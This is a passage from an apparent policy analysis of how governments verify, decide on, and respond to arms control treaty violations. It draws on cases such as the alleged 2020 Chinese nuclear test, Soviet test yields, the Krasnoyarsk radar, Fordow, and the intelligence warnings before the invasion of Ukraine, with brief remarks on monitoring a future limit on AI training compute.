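In a more recent case, the evidence has stayed ambiguous. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Both countries have signed but not ratified the treaty, which is not yet in force.

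The accusation came 67 months after the alleged test. The United States has not said when its analysts became confident, so that figure includes any time officials spent deciding whether to go public. The State Department had already reported in August 2019 that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but it did not conclude that China had broken the treaty.

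The main public evidence is a small tremor. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 "explosion" 450 miles away at Lop Nor, China's old test site. Aaj TV's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he had since looked at additional data. National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020* reports that he ruled out mining and an earthquake.

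DiNanno also said that China had hidden the test by decoupling, or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies of Sciences study, which found that decoupling could reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of up to 70 in salt and 20 to 40 in rock. China's past tests at Lop Nor were in granite and other rock, where a decoupled 300-ton test would look like one of about 8 to 15 tons.

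China has denied the accusation throughout. Its Foreign Ministry called the claims "outright lies" in a statement reported by Michigan Public (2026), and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests, which President Trump had announced in October 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) also quoted its ambassador in Vienna, who pointed out that the test-ban treaty's monitoring body, the CTBTO, had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test.

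The CTBTO's fuller statement gives neither side much support. CTBTO (2026) said its network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at the time in question, and gave coordinates about 60 km apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more. Both events were far below that level, so the CTBTO could not determine their cause from the data alone. The network's failure to identify a test is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

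Other specialists have not settled the matter either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found that the signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as they might be in an explosion. But earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one station has a good recording, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Rodgers and Bermudez, two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examined pictures of the site in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* quotes them as finding nothing conclusive "to support or disprove" the accusation, and a test could have taken place outside the area they examined.

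The public evidence does not establish that the alleged test took place, though the United States may have better evidence that it has not released. The seismological findings are not independent in the sense the calculation requires, because they all concern the same brief disturbance, and an unusual earthquake could produce misleading readings at every station that recorded it. No one can observe the event again. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes how scientists can search old recordings for weak signals by comparing them with the waveforms of known events. This may recover signals the first analysis missed, but it adds no new kind of source. On-site inspections would add one, but the treaty provides for them only once it is in force.

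On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground in an experiment meant to help detect small nuclear explosions, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of test China is accused of hiding. Recordings from such experiments could reduce the number of false alarms and missed tests.

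### Ambiguous and decisive evidence

Evidence is ambiguous when innocent conduct would produce it about as often as a violation would. This ambiguity usually comes from dual-use activity, which has both permitted and forbidden purposes. Ifft observes that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry can make biological weapons, so the capability is almost no evidence of a violation. Similarly, a large data center can train a forbidden AI model or run permitted ones.

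More time does not always make an assessment more confident. In August 2021, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* discussed reports that researchers at a Wuhan laboratory had fallen ill in the autumn of 2019. Even confirmed hospital admissions would not have shown where the pandemic began, because the symptoms fitted other illnesses. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned toward a natural origin with low confidence, one agency favored a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and analysts at three others could not agree. In January 2025, more than three years later, the CIA still had low confidence in its judgment.

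Evidence is decisive when innocent conduct hardly ever produces it. Suppose a check catches 90% of violations, like those in the table, but flags only one innocent case in a thousand. A positive result multiplies the odds of a violation by 900, which raises the probability from 5% to 98% at once. Three ordinary checks take nine weeks to reach a slightly lower probability. The photographs from al-Kibar had roughly this effect once analysts had matched them to the building.

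How much evidence a government needs also depends on what the rules prohibit. The test-ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions but not preparations for them, so new tunnels at Lop Nor would not prove a violation even if their purpose were clear. Syria's agreement with the IAEA, by contrast, obliged it to declare any reactor it built. A secret reactor broke that obligation whatever its purpose, so the agencies' low confidence about a weapons program did not weaken the case that Syria had violated the agreement.

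## Why does a government take time to agree that a treaty has been violated?

Even when intelligence agencies are confident about what a state has done, the government must still decide whether those actions violate a treaty. In his 2018 statement on the 9M729, Coats said that the "interagency US policy community" makes compliance determinations, while intelligence agencies analyze the activities in question. Officials from several departments have to decide what the treaty forbids, whether an exception applies, and how sure the government must be before it accuses another state.

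### The American process

U.S. law requires the president to report to Congress each year on whether the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the department prepares this report and supplies the legal expertise, while the intelligence agencies supply the facts. The director of national intelligence must concur, and the department also consults the secretaries of defense and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

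Officials first interpret the precise wording of the obligation under international law. They then compare it with what they know of the accused state's conduct from intelligence, inspections, public sources and diplomacy, including any explanation the state has given. They call the conduct a "violation" if they determine that it is contrary to the obligation, or a "compliance concern" if they have reason to suspect a breach but the facts or the law remain uncertain. In the 1980s officials also used an intermediate category, "likely violation".

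The report can be slow to appear. It states the whole government's position, so many agencies have to clear the text. The 2025 edition came out in April and covered the previous calendar year, so some of the conduct it described was 15 months old. The George W. Bush administration was much slower. It issued its report on 2001 in June 2003 and its report on 2002 and 2003 in August 2005, then no more for over three years, according to Arms Control Today's *Compliance Report Delays Continue*.

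Another State Department report, on transfers of weapons technology, had a similar problem. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that the department took nearly three years to prepare one edition. The department grouped cases by year and held back each group until every case in it was resolved, so one difficult case could delay all the others. Officials told the auditors that negotiations and relations with the countries concerned could also cause delay.

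Publication dates overstate the time needed for a finding, since officials may agree long before they publish. They can also announce an urgent finding separately or put it in a classified annex.

### Russia's refusal of inspections

The New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. On 8 August 2022 the United States gave notice that it intended to inspect a Russian site, and the next day Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt from inspection. Russia had announced the refusal itself, so analysts did not have to confirm it, and American officials only had to decide whether the treaty allowed it.

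*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes the legal dispute. The treaty's protocol let a party temporarily exempt facilities from inspection. Russia invoked this clause, arguing that American travel and visa restrictions prevented its inspectors from reaching the United States. The State Department replied that the clause applied to specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had not cited any.

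In November 2022 Russia also called off a session of the treaty's consultative commission, four days before it was to begin. Russia blamed poor relations, but the treaty required the parties to hold a session within 45 days after the proposed date and made no exception for poor relations. In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying with either obligation.

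The finding on inspections came five to six months after Russia's refusal. Russia did not break the rule on the commission until the 45 days had run out, in late December at the earliest, so that finding came within about six weeks. The legal argument about inspections was hardly more complicated, so the lawyers probably did not need five months for it. Officials may have hoped that Russia would relent. The finding also appeared in the department's yearly report on the treaty, so the reporting calendar may have determined the date. When the facts are public and the text is clear, a government can probably reach a finding within weeks.

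Russia rejected the finding, and on 21 February President Putin suspended Russian participation in the treaty. His foreign ministry mainly blamed American policy toward Russia since the invasion of Ukraine, so the finding may not have provoked the suspension.

### The size of Soviet nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify it until 1990, but from 1976 both governments said they were observing it. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect explosions of that size, but measuring their yield was harder.

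Seismologists first measured an explosion's magnitude, M, from the waves that reached distant stations. They then calculated its yield, q, from the formula

M = A + B log q + bias correction.

The constants A and B came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits them well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looks larger than an equal one in Nevada. The bias correction is meant to remove this difference.

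American scientists had known about this effect since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the Air Force center that monitored Soviet tests nonetheless began reporting yields well above 150 kilotons in 1976. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet Union rejected the charge.

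In 1977 the center's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction. It recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. In the Alaskan figures, for example, the formula overstated the yield by a factor of 3.75. The scale is logarithmic, so half the correction would still leave an overstatement by a factor of √3.75, or about 1.94.

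| True yield (kilotons) | Estimate with no correction | Estimate with half the correction | Estimate with the full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 188 | 97 | 50 |
| 80 | 300 | 155 | 80 |
| 150 | 563 | 290 | 150 |

In this example, a test at just over half the limit looks like a violation even after the revision. The true bias in Kazakhstan may have been smaller than in Alaska, but the error was in the same direction.

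The measurements also varied at random. Officials described the method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. About half of tests exactly at the limit would therefore appear to exceed it, even with a perfect correction. Van der Vink and Paine report that when scientists applied the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still measured above 150 kilotons, but all were within the range of random variation expected from legal tests.

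Combining three independent types of seismic wave would have reduced the uncertainty to a factor of 1.5, or between 100 and 225 kilotons for a test at the limit. The treaty also provided for the two sides to exchange data from past tests, which would have helped to establish the bias, but only after ratification. Some senators opposed ratification because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately. Their doubts helped to delay the exchange, which might have settled the question, until June 1988.

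Between 1981 and 1990 the US executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, although several technical reviews had found no basis for the charge. It was more lenient about its own tests. In 1988 Soviet scientists visited Nevada to watch a demonstration of CORRTEX, the American government's preferred method of measuring yield, which tracks the shock wave with a cable buried beside the explosion. *The Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons. The State Department declared the test within the limit, and the American negotiator said neither side had a problem with it.

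In February 1990, nearly 14 years after the first high estimates, George H. W. Bush's administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. By then the two countries had negotiated new rules for measuring each other's explosions on site, and in September the Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

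Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute lasted so long because the officials who judged whether test limits were verifiable opposed any further limits. Doubts about verifying a 150-kiloton threshold were useful in arguing against a complete ban. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, described the same strategy in 1988. He wrote that some in the government welcomed time spent on monitoring methods that would be useless for a complete ban, because it made one easier to resist.

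Domestic politics can also speed up a finding. The United States first raised the Krasnoyarsk radar with the Soviet Union in 1983 and reported its finding in 1984. The radar's location was easy to establish, but the administration also had a reason to publicize the radar. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) notes that President Reagan had just announced a missile defense program that was incompatible with the ABM Treaty, so a Soviet breach of that treaty helped him answer his critics.

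Governments that want to protect a treaty or a negotiation tend to give the other side the benefit of the doubt. SIPRI argues that this is usually true of leaders who have taken political risks to get a treaty ratified. In 2007 Russia tested a single-warhead missile, the Topol-M, with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The START treaty then in force prohibited adding warheads to an existing type and required any new type to be substantially different. Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally have counted as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of additional warheads. The United States apparently decided not to pursue it, and the two sides agreed that Russia would mark the new missile's container with a red box so that inspectors could tell the missiles apart.

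Protecting intelligence sources delays an accusation more than it delays a private finding, because officials can keep a finding classified, but an accused state will ask for proof. In the 1980s the Soviet Union encrypted the data its missiles transmitted during flight tests. When the United States complained that this impeded verification, Soviet representatives asked which data the Americans needed. The American delegation was reluctant to answer because a reply would have revealed how the United States collected and analyzed the signals. Similar caution may help explain why the United States took so long to name the 9M729 publicly.

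A declared violation also creates pressure to act. It can justify countermeasures under international law, and the United States began withholding treaty data from Russia after finding that Russia had violated New START. A government without a good response may prefer to report a "concern", which commits it to less. That choice can draw criticism at home. Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, called that year's report "an exercise in ambiguity" and urged Congress to demand a more thorough analysis.

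### How much proof is enough

In *The politics of verification* (SIPRI, 1985), the physicist Allan Krass argued that there is no objective answer to how much verification is adequate. Seismologists can calculate the chance of detecting a secret test of a given size, but they cannot determine whether a 30% chance is enough to deter the other side or 90% is needed to reassure the state doing the monitoring. The answer depends on how much the parties distrust each other and what they think a state could gain from a successful violation.

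Krass used a classification that divides American attitudes toward treaty violations into three schools. The substantive school worries only about violations large enough to matter militarily. The legalistic school worries about every breach, because it shows whether the other side can be trusted. The metaphysical school presumes that the other side is cheating and demands proof that it is not, which no monitoring system can provide.

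Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* studies the test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) summarizes her argument that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable answers, but that political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. In early 1963, for example, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete test ban and the United States wanted seven, but neither figure came from seismology.

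U.S. administrations disagreed about how much uncertainty in measuring the size of Soviet tests was acceptable under the threshold test ban. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor of two. They reasoned that the United States would detect a sustained program of larger tests, and that a single one would bring little military advantage. The Reagan administration treated the same uncertainty as a serious defect. Its witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons, the treaty's limit, might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, so a cheating state could not count on the error to hide it.

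In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said the United States considered a violation likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance "beyond reasonable doubt", which was its aim. He was treating a lack of proof of compliance as evidence of a violation, much as Krass's metaphysical school does. Technical work still mattered because it showed that the estimates were too high. It may also have led to the softer wording of 1990, but this is harder to establish because relations with Moscow had improved by then.

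The argument explains less about the New START finding, because nobody disputed what Russia had done and the treaty's text left little room for interpretation. Politics affected what the United States chose to insist on. It did not accuse Russia of exceeding the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, and Russia had declared 1,549 in September 2022. Members of the substantive school might have tolerated a longer gap in inspections, as both governments had since 2020. But they would have been judging how much the breach mattered, and could hardly have denied that Russia had breached the treaty.

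Krass preferred the substantive approach, which judges violations by military criteria, because he thought such criteria would be less vulnerable to changes in political mood. There is little sign in the American record that governments follow them. The United States pressed its complaint about the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk for years, although the radar's military value was doubtful, but did not pursue one about Russia's RS-24 missile.

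Daley expects the same disputes over a limit on training compute. Governments would have to decide how large an undeclared training run they must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability, and how to count a run split between several sites. Opponents could cite any imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement could not be verified. He proposes that the parties test monitoring methods together before their positions become fixed, and agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach.

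## What does consulting allies add, and how long does it take?

A government can leave the treaty or strengthen its own forces alone, but most other responses to a violation need help from abroad. Sanctions do less damage if the accused state can trade with someone else. Troops sent abroad need bases there. In February 2022, the United States sent soldiers to Germany, Poland and Romania to reassure NATO's eastern members. In treaty bodies and at the Security Council, the injured state has at most one vote.

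Allies can also strengthen the evidence. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College monograph on American intelligence sharing, notes that partners may exchange raw data, divide up the work of collecting it, or host each other's monitoring equipment. An ally provides an independent check only if it has its own sources, though one that just rereads American reports may still notice a mistake in their interpretation. Agreement from abroad also makes an accusation more legitimate. The United States has needed that legitimacy more since 2003, when it justified invading Iraq with false claims about weapons of mass destruction.

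Allies seldom accept a finding on trust. Their own analysts may read the evidence differently, and their governments have trade and diplomatic relations to protect. They usually ask to see the evidence, which is often secret.

### The disclosure dilemma

States often withhold evidence that would persuade others, because sharing it would expose how they obtained it. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a "disclosure dilemma" in *Secrets in Global Governance*. Revealing a violation brings "incrimination benefits," such as joint penalties, but it also brings "adaptation costs" if the violator, or anyone else under observation, changes its behavior to escape detection. The dilemma arises only when both are substantial. For example, a state loses little by publishing a satellite picture of a secret plant if the owner already knows about the satellite or cannot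 afford to move the plant underground.

In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons program. Carnegie and Carson report that American officials knew publicity would help other states prevent and punish the program, but they kept quiet. The United States did publish its evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, with great diplomatic effect. In March 1963, the director of the CIA circulated an assessment that the disclosures had harmed American intelligence collection. During the Yugoslav wars, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders, who then destroyed mass graves and scattered the evidence.

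Removing the sensitive details is a poor solution because other states then have only the accuser's word. The invented figures below show why a government might prefer to stay silent, and how that could change if an international organization kept its secrets.

| Choice | Incrimination benefit | Adaptation cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish all the evidence | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Publish only the conclusion | 2 | 3 | −1 |
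| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show the evidence in confidence to an organization that checks it and publishes its own verdict | 8 | 4 | +4 |

Once the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia had procedures for protecting confidential information, the United States gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević.

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the argument on nuclear intelligence, using new data on what states had disclosed to the IAEA and analyzing all cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell, even though more sharing should, if anything, reveal more suspicious sites. But the evidence is historical, and other changes, such as wider powers for inspectors, may explain part of the result.

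When states share intelligence confidentially, they choose what to hand over, so they can influence whom the organization investigates. The organization also has to judge material whose origin it may not know. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, saw "a danger in telling us without revealing the actual sources", according to Arms Control Law's *More Gold from Blix on the IAEA’s use of Information* (2013). He also thought inspectors could not have a decent relationship with a country that took them for spies. His successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, did not publish intelligence the agency had received about Iran because the agency could not authenticate it. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing is risky for both sides but considers it critical to effective verification.

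Governments may expose some violations and keep quiet about others to preserve a treaty, as well as to protect sources. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations can weaken the rules, because other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by it.

### Fordow

A small group of allies can also check the evidence in secret. The United States, Britain and France did this with Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran was building under a mountain near Qom. Their leaders announced its existence together on 25 September 2009, and American officials briefed reporters the same day (White House, *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009).

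International inspectors were already watching Iran's main enrichment plant at Natanz, so the intelligence services expected Iran to build a secret one and looked for it. The officials said they had known about the site "for several years" but would not name the year. Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site* reported that satellites had shown underground digging. The services had information from the beginning that the plant was for centrifuges, but the early construction could have served several purposes, so they waited until it fit only one. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few for commercial fuel but enough to make material for one or two bombs a year.

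Barack Obama first heard about Iran's secret enrichment site as president-elect. In the summer of 2009, senior American officials asked U.S. intelligence agencies to work with their British and French counterparts on a joint presentation for the IAEA. Iran then found out that the site was no longer secret, and the three governments expected it to declare the plant itself. They had otherwise planned to reveal it early in any talks with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*.

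Iran's letter reached the IAEA on Monday, 21 September. It mentioned a "pilot-scale enrichment plant" and gave almost no details. On Wednesday the Americans alerted other leaders who were in New York for the UN General Assembly, including President Medvedev of Russia. On Thursday the three services briefed the IAEA in Vienna. By Friday, when reporters questioned the officials, the agency had asked Iran for access to the site.

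The public stage took four days because the three governments had already agreed on what the evidence showed and had been preparing the presentation for months. They could also argue that Iran had broken its safeguards rules, which required it to declare a new plant when it decided to build one. Iran said it had withdrawn from that rule in March 2007, but the IAEA held that it could not withdraw on its own. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the three governments' intelligence services dated the start of construction to before March 2007, which would make the failure to declare the plant a violation even if the withdrawal was valid.

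The response was fast partly because of preparation and partly because Iran had learned of the surveillance, so disclosure could do less harm to sources and the dilemma was less severe. Governments outside the group did not move as quickly. Germany, Russia and China received the technical evidence only on Friday. President Hu Jintao had met Obama that week without hearing about the plant, and on Thursday a Chinese spokesman was still arguing against sanctions. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* records that Medvedev expressed concern and urged Iran to cooperate with inspectors. Russia and China, which could both veto sanctions, had only begun to study the case.

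The response as a whole was not quick either. If detection dates from the discovery of the site, the response delay (L) includes the years governments spent watching it. One reporter asked why they had not spoken up earlier, since a finished plant is harder to get rid of than an unfinished one. An official answered that premature disclosure would have been "a terrible mistake". That is plausible, because Iran could have claimed an innocent purpose for a half-built tunnel. But by September 2009 the plant may have been only months from being able to operate. Once exposed, the plant was no longer useful as a secret site, but it was still central to the debate about Iran's breakout time in 2015.

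### The warnings about Ukraine

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States again had to persuade allies with secret evidence, this time against a deadline, although the invasion was not an arms control violation. Jones gives most of the dates. In mid-October 2021, advisers used intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images to tell President Biden that Russia was planning a large invasion. On 30 and 31 October, at a summit in Rome, Biden shared some of the details with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible.

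Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of NATO's 30 members in mid-November. Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states agreed with her. French and German officials said that Russia would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the troops it had assembled. Others thought the buildup was an exercise or a bluff, and some feared that a strong reaction might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Ukraine's own leaders also had doubts. President Zelensky found the warnings too vague and worried that they would cause economic panic.

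After about a month of briefings and telephone calls, the allies still disagreed about the intelligence but agreed to start planning in case it was right. NBC Bay Area reported that France and Germany had blocked NATO's early crisis planning system but relented in December. Consultation had therefore produced joint preparations one to two months after the Rome summit. Governments can accept a plan more easily than an intelligence finding, because they lose little by planning if the warning turns out to be wrong.

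The United States also decided to publish some of its intelligence. Officials from several agencies proposed items that might disrupt Russia's plans or propaganda, and intelligence experts decided which of these they could release without revealing sources or methods.

| Date | What American officials made public | Days before the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December | Plans for an attack on several fronts with up to 175,000 troops, with a map and satellite photographs | 83 |
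| 14 January | Russian operatives in place to stage a false attack on Russian speakers in eastern Ukraine | 41 |
| 20 January | Russian recruitment of Ukrainian officials for a future government, with four names | 35 |
| 28 January | Field hospitals and blood supplies near Ukraine | 27 |
| 3 February | A Russian plan to film a fake atrocity as a pretext for war | 21 |
| 11 February | A warning that the invasion could begin "any day now" | 13 |

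The first release came about seven weeks after Biden's briefing, and from mid-January new ones followed roughly every week. Britain did its own analysis of the plan for a fake video and publicly agreed with the American account. The releases did not stop the invasion, and Jones warns that each one showed Russia a person or organization that the United States was watching.

France and Germany stayed unconvinced partly because the Americans would not show them all the raw intelligence. Memories of Iraq made them less willing to accept conclusions without it. But both countries appeared to be seeing similar military intelligence, so secrecy does not explain everything. *Blinded By Bias* (2025), a study by the Dutch research institute HCSS, finds that French leaders were committed to continuing negotiations over eastern Ukraine and thought a large war would be irrational. The study attributes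 the wider failure within NATO mainly to misreading the evidence.

The two explanations are hard to separate. Satellite pictures could show allies where Russian troops were, but the intercepts and human sources were better evidence of what Putin intended and were the hardest to share. The French and Germans were also right that the force was too small to occupy Ukraine, but Putin attacked with it anyway.

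### Consulting in sequence or from the start

A government that consults in sequence completes its own finding and then presents it to allies, who only then begin their assessment. Sometimes it has already chosen its response as well. In November 2018, Coats went to Brussels to explain a withdrawal from the INF Treaty that Trump had already announced, according to AFP's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* (2018). Alternatively, allies can examine the same evidence together while each government is still deciding.

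If a national finding takes F months and consultation takes C, doing one after the other takes F + C months. Joint examination takes the longer of F and C, plus k months for coordination, so it is faster whenever k is less than the shorter of the two. In the earlier example of the missile brigade, consulting allies during the internal debate saved three months. If coordination added a month, the saving would fall to two.

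France's behavior suggests that how the United States consults its allies matters. In 2009 French analysts helped build the case against Iran, and France's president announced it beside Obama. In 2021 French officials received mostly American conclusions and doubted them. The comparison is imperfect, because identifying a centrifuge plant is easier than predicting a leader's decision. The United States may also choose to work most closely with governments that are likely to agree with it.

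Examining the evidence jointly makes leaks more likely, because more people know about it for longer. It also makes the allies' checks less independent, though each service could limit this by writing down its own assessment before comparing it with the others. States could also agree in advance to share monitoring data, for instance on AI training, so that nobody has to decide during a crisis whether to reveal a source.

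## What happens when the violator is confronted?

A government that finds a violation usually raises it with the other state before imposing a penalty. The accused may have an innocent explanation that analysts missed, or it may correct the breach quietly. Ifft puts missed deadlines, incomplete data and mistakes by commanders who misunderstand their obligations in a separate category of unintentional violations. Private talks may be enough to end these. The accused can usually also claim a right to consultation, because the main bilateral arms control treaties set up commissions for such disputes. The ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), where American and Soviet officials could raise doubts about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous".

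The mildest form of confrontation is a question or protest from one diplomat to another. A bilateral commission is more formal but still secret, so officials can discuss classified evidence and the accused can back down without embarrassment. A clarification request puts specific questions in writing. The IAEA sent Iran a list of questions on 26 February 2003 and received written answers 14 weeks later. An ultimatum adds a deadline, such as the 60 days the United States gave Russia in December 2018.

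American officials disagreed about how well the SCC worked. In 1979 the Carter administration said that in every case the United States had raised there, either the Soviet Union had stopped the activity or later information had removed the concern. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under Reagan, thought that Carter's officials had simply accepted the violations. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*) that "the problem is violations", whereas the SCC was a technical forum for ambiguities.

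### The Krasnoyarsk radar

American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union began building the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1981 or 1982. A satellite detected it in July 1983, and the United States raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) a few months later. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) describes the exchange, drawing on a secret American report. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, asked the Soviet Union to stop construction until the two sides had settled the matter. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge "groundless". He said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

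Ellis replied that the radar pointed the wrong way to follow Soviet spacecraft into orbit or back to the ground, and that it closely resembled known early-warning radars. It also faced the horizon, not upward as a radar built to track satellites would. The Soviet delegation then argued that nobody could judge the radar until it was operating. Waiting until then would have defeated the purpose of the rule. The treaty restricted large radars because they take five to seven years to build, so an illegal one would give the other side years of warning that a national missile defense might follow.

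Koch and colleagues trace how the American findings became firmer, from "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984 to a violation, without qualification, in February 1985 and "a significant violation of a central element" of the treaty in December 1988. The Soviet position changed much more than that of the United States, which insisted throughout that the Soviet Union tear the radar down.

| Date | Soviet position | Months since detection |
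|---|---|---|
| Late 1983 | The radar is legal and construction will continue | A few |
| October 1985 | Construction will stop if the United States stops work on radars in Greenland and Britain | 27 |
| October 1987 | Construction will stop for a year | 51 |
| July 1988 | The radar will go if the United States keeps to the ABM Treaty for nine or ten more years | 60 |
| September 1988 | The site could become an international space center | 62 |
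| September 1989 | The radar will go without conditions | 74 |
| October 1989 | The radar was a violation | 75 |

In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took a group that included three members of Congress to the radar site. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that the visitors took more than 1,000 photographs and that no one interfered. The congressmen concluded that the radar was meant for early warning and was poorly suited to tracking satellites or directing a missile defense. They also thought construction was at too early a stage to count as a violation, which was close to the Soviet argument. The visit weakened both the Soviet cover story, that the radar was for tracking satellites, and the most alarming American theory, that it would direct a missile defense, but it left the legal dispute unchanged.

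Soviet officials already knew that their radar violated the ABM Treaty. Katayev (1986), a member of the Central Committee's staff, conceded in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inward. The National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* reproduces in translation a November 1987 memo on how to handle the dispute, signed by Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, the defense minister, the head of the KGB and three others. They proposed to keep bargaining over the American radars. As a "last resort", they would offer to dismantle the Soviet radar's equipment if both sides promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. Moscow made a similar offer publicly eight months later. Uncertainty about the facts did not cause the delay of at least 33 months between Katayev's note and Moscow's unconditional promise to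 dismantle the radar.

The two sides came close to a settlement at a review of the treaty in Geneva in August 1988. Messages in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the review describe private lunches between William Burns, who led the American delegation, and Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet diplomat. Karpov admitted that the radar was in the wrong place and hinted that Moscow might have to destroy it. He asked that, if the Soviet Union gave way, the United States not "rub its nose in it". Six days after the first lunch, he said that he had no instructions to offer destruction and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it. The review ended without agreement, and Gorbachev did not concede for another year.

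Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament on 23 October 1989 that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), evidence that dismantling had begun appeared only in late May 1990, 82 months after detection. By February 1993 the larger of the two main buildings was down from 19 stories to five.

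The response delay (L) shortens to 51 months if it ends with the halt in construction. American officials had expected the radar to be working by 1987 or 1988, but the Soviet Union never finished it. The very slow response still came in time because the radar took years to build and was useless until complete.

### What changed Moscow's mind

Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to constant American pressure at the highest level and Gorbachev's wish for better relations. For years, the United States did little to back up that pressure. It adopted no countermeasure aimed specifically at the radar. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later.

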